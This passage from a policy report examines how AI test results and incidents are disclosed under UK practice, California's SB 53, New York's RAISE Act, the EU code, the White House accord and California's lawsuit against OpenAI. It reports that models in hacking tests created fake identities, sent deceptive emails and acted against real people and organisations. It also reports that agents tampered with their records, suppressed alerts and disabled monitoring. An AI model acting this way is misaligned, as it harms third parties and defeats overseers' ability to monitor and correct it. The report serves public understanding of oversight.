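The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models under agreements with developers, but it has published findings that were awkward for both the developers and itself. Nolan (2026) summarised one case from the summer of 2026 in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. During the institute's hacking tests, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails.

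The institute disclosed that it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. It said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents, and admitted that its researchers did not fully understand why the models had turned to real targets. Readers therefore learned which models were involved, under what conditions, and how to interpret the count, without the institute revealing anything that would be much help to an attacker.

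By contrast, another Axios *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, reported that the White House framework contained no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that happen before a model's release. American officials have published test results before, as when the American and British institutes released a joint report on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. But the agreements that gave the American testers access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service, so publication was voluntary.

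The British institute also chooses what to publish and does not report on every model it tests, so its silence about a particular model is as hard to interpret as METR's. Readers can check some of its methods because it publishes Inspect, the software it uses for many of its tests, but they can't check the private tasks it runs on that software.

### State laws and the European code

Laws can require publication even when a company or official would rather not publish. SB 53, which California enacted on 29 September 2025 according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, was the first American law of this kind for the most advanced models.

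The law applies most fully to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish, in a system card or elsewhere, a summary of their assessments of that risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also report certain serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Those reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office must produce an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

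SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Avoiding embarrassment or lawsuits is not a permitted reason. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, to the extent it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full text for five years. No official approves the redactions beforehand. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size.

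New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it largely follows the approach to publication in California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to receive reports. Unlike SB 53, Illinois' SB 315 requires audits, starting in 2028.

The European Union relies more on private reports to a regulator. Its AI Act is binding, and developers can show they comply with its rules for the most powerful models by following a voluntary Code of Practice. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter sends a model report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, by the time it puts a model on the European market. The developer must describe its tests and their results in the report and justify its decision that the risk is acceptable. It can redact the report only if national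 security law requires it to.

Under the code, developers disclose much less to the public. They publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out commercially sensitive material or anything that would weaken their safeguards. But the EU publishes its criteria for which models face these duties, while the American threshold is classified, according to *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley.

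### A missing danger threshold

To compare the two systems, consider the water-company test again. The model found thirteen of forty hidden files, and the danger threshold was twenty. Suppose the developer recorded this in an internal document but removed the number twenty before publishing. The published version would say only that the model stayed below the threshold for concern.

| Reader | Under California's SB 53 | Under the EU code |
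|---|---|---|
| The public | A note of what kind of information is missing and why, as far as the reason allows | A summary that can omit the threshold without a note |
| The authority | The same as the public, unless the attorney general obtains the full text | The threshold, the result and the developer's reasoning |
| An auditor | No audit required; an outside evaluator sees what its agreement allows | An independent evaluator, where the code calls for one, sees what it needs for its own assessment |

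The European AI Office could see that the score of thirteen was not far below the threshold of twenty and that, with so few files, the model's true ability might be even closer to it. It could then ask for more tests. A reader in California could not judge how close the result was, but could dispute the stated reason for the omission. "Trade secret" would be a poor reason to withhold a threshold. "Public safety" would be a better one if the developer feared that a future model would deliberately score just below it.

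SB 53, the California rule, also has a gap. It requires a developer to describe its approach to setting thresholds, and a developer might satisfy that by explaining its method without writing down the number. It would then have nothing to redact and so no note to publish. The same difference between redacting information and omitting it made METR's private questions to Anthropic so important.

An auditor could find such an omission by comparing the public document with the test records. When SB 315's audits begin in 2028, their value to readers will depend heavily on whether the auditor sees those records and can report publicly that a label is wrong. METR was able to tell readers that a passage marked as intellectual property contained none. If an auditor could tell only the company, the company might correct the error, but readers would not know about it.

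If the NSA told a developer the government's classified threshold for dangerous hacking ability, the developer could lawfully leave it out of its California documents, and American law would probably bar it from telling the AI Office. European officials could then be reviewing a model without knowing that the NSA considered it dangerous.

### Models that only the developer uses

Most disclosure rules begin to apply when a company releases a model, so they don't cover unreleased models that a company uses internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Nolan notes that earlier proposals for regulating AI had the same gap.

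The White House framework only briefly addresses developers' internal use of unreleased models. Axios reported that employees would have limited access to a model during the government's review, which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own staff. But companies submit versions that are almost ready for release, so their staff may already have been using earlier versions for months. In Europe, the model report is due when a model goes on the market, so there may be no report for a model that is never marketed.

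California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential. The public sees only the developer's general description, in its published framework, of how it manages such risks.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, sorts the information companies should disclose about internally deployed models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. It weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each kind, and is meant to help with public documents and the private reports required in California, New York and Europe.

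Usage is one kind of information that a company could divide between the public and a government authority. The company could tell the public that hundreds of copies of an unreleased model were writing code without a person approving each step. That would reveal a good deal about the risk and little about how to build the model. The exact permissions of those copies and the places where monitoring was weak would be more useful to an intruder, so the company could report them only to the authority.

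State incident rules may not cover internal models well either. Axios reported that existing state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a reportable incident if it causes death or injury, and the attack is not known to have hurt anyone. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that the agents' tampering with their records met that test, but a company could argue in good faith that it did not.

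### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls on models during training and use, covering cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
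2. An internal team to confirm that those controls work and fix any problems.
3. Outside auditors to assess the controls independently.
4. A committee of independent board members to review the audits and make sure that the company acts on them.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding".

Two law firms' summaries, Baker Botts's and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), mention no duty to publish the audits. Under the terms they describe, the auditor's report goes to the board. A company could fulfil all four commitments without telling the public what the auditor examined, what it found, or whether the board rejected its advice. The audits could still make models safer, because a board can order changes that outsiders can only request. But knowing only that an audit took place is as uninformative to outsiders as knowing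 only that a model passed a secret government test.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates that the companies and the administration agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and their board committees will aim to meet by the same day to review compliance. Outsiders should be able to read the announcement, but it need not include any results.

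A company can do more than the accord requires. According to ITPro, OpenAI said that its November agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire also supported its commitments under the accord. Those evaluators are due to publish reports, but the public's right to read them comes from the agreements rather than the accord, so another signatory could hire an auditor whose work remained entirely private.

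### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Lawsuits can also bring out information that a company has not published. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's law on unfair competition. It was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Bonta wants the court to order safer testing and make the company pay for past violations.

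California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that this exceeds both what OpenAI had disclosed publicly and what outside researchers had found. If that is true, an official inquiry uncovered incidents that OpenAI had left out of months of voluntary reports. OpenAI had adopted a policy on 16 September of disclosing such incidents "even when significance is uncertain", so readers could fairly ask which incidents it had left out and why.

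The number is hard to interpret without a definition. It could include anything from an agent that visited a forbidden website to the attack on Hugging Face, and several entries could be parts of one event. The British institute's 19 unauthorised actions would have sounded like 19 separate failures if the institute had not explained them.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the 80 incidents. No court has tested these claims.

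OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so. He also pointed to its steps since the Hugging Face attack, including publishing a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notifying the affected organisations and strengthening its safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own models, which supports his claim that the problem is widespread but does not rebut the charge that OpenAI withheld information from the state.

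### How lawsuits change what companies write down

In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over records that nobody outside knew existed. If the company objects, a judge decides. Judges often allow only the other side's lawyers and experts to see sensitive documents, which can keep trade secrets from rivals. The public usually learns more if the documents become evidence at trial, but the case may settle first. During the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman in spring 2026, a coalition of OpenAI's critics said that new evidence about the company was emerging (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

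Officials can start collecting evidence before anyone sues. After the Hugging Face attack, attorneys general from 16 states, led by Iowa's, warned OpenAI to preserve its documents on unreleased models, safety policies and testing, Forkast reported. A company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks penalties in court. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) went further in August by issuing a subpoena. Baker Botts expects an investigation of several AI companies by the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, to compel documents and testimony from executives too. Officials can keep much of what they collect confidential, so at first these inquiries may inform governments more than the public.

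The same threat can discourage people from writing things down. If an engineer notices a hole in a test environment, a frank email saying "we should stop this test today" may get it fixed, but the email could also become the most damaging document in a later trial. The engineer may mention the problem in a call instead. Managers may ask lawyers to direct the investigation so that they can claim privilege over the report. An order to preserve documents doesn't help if nobody wrote the warning down, and an embedded evaluator who arrives a month later will find no record of it.

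Voluntary reports carry a similar risk. California relied partly on OpenAI's own disclosures in its complaint against the company. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that its agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as a research report in which the company found that more capable models were harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer.

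But silence has legal risks too. Part of California's case is that OpenAI misled people about how carefully it tested its models, and it is harder to accuse a company of deception over a problem it described accurately and promptly. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A well-advised developer might therefore publish the facts of an incident but avoid putting its opinions about who was at fault in writing. Readers would then get a reliable account of the incident but a poor explanation of its causes.

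A 2005 federal law lets American hospitals send analyses of their medical errors to specialist safety organisations, and patients' lawyers generally can't use those analyses in court. They can still use the patient's ordinary medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's analysis of an incident but not its test logs, so that engineers could write frankly about a failure and courts could still obtain the evidence of it. Lawmakers would have to define "analysis" carefully, because a company could otherwise hide an awkward test result by calling it analysis.
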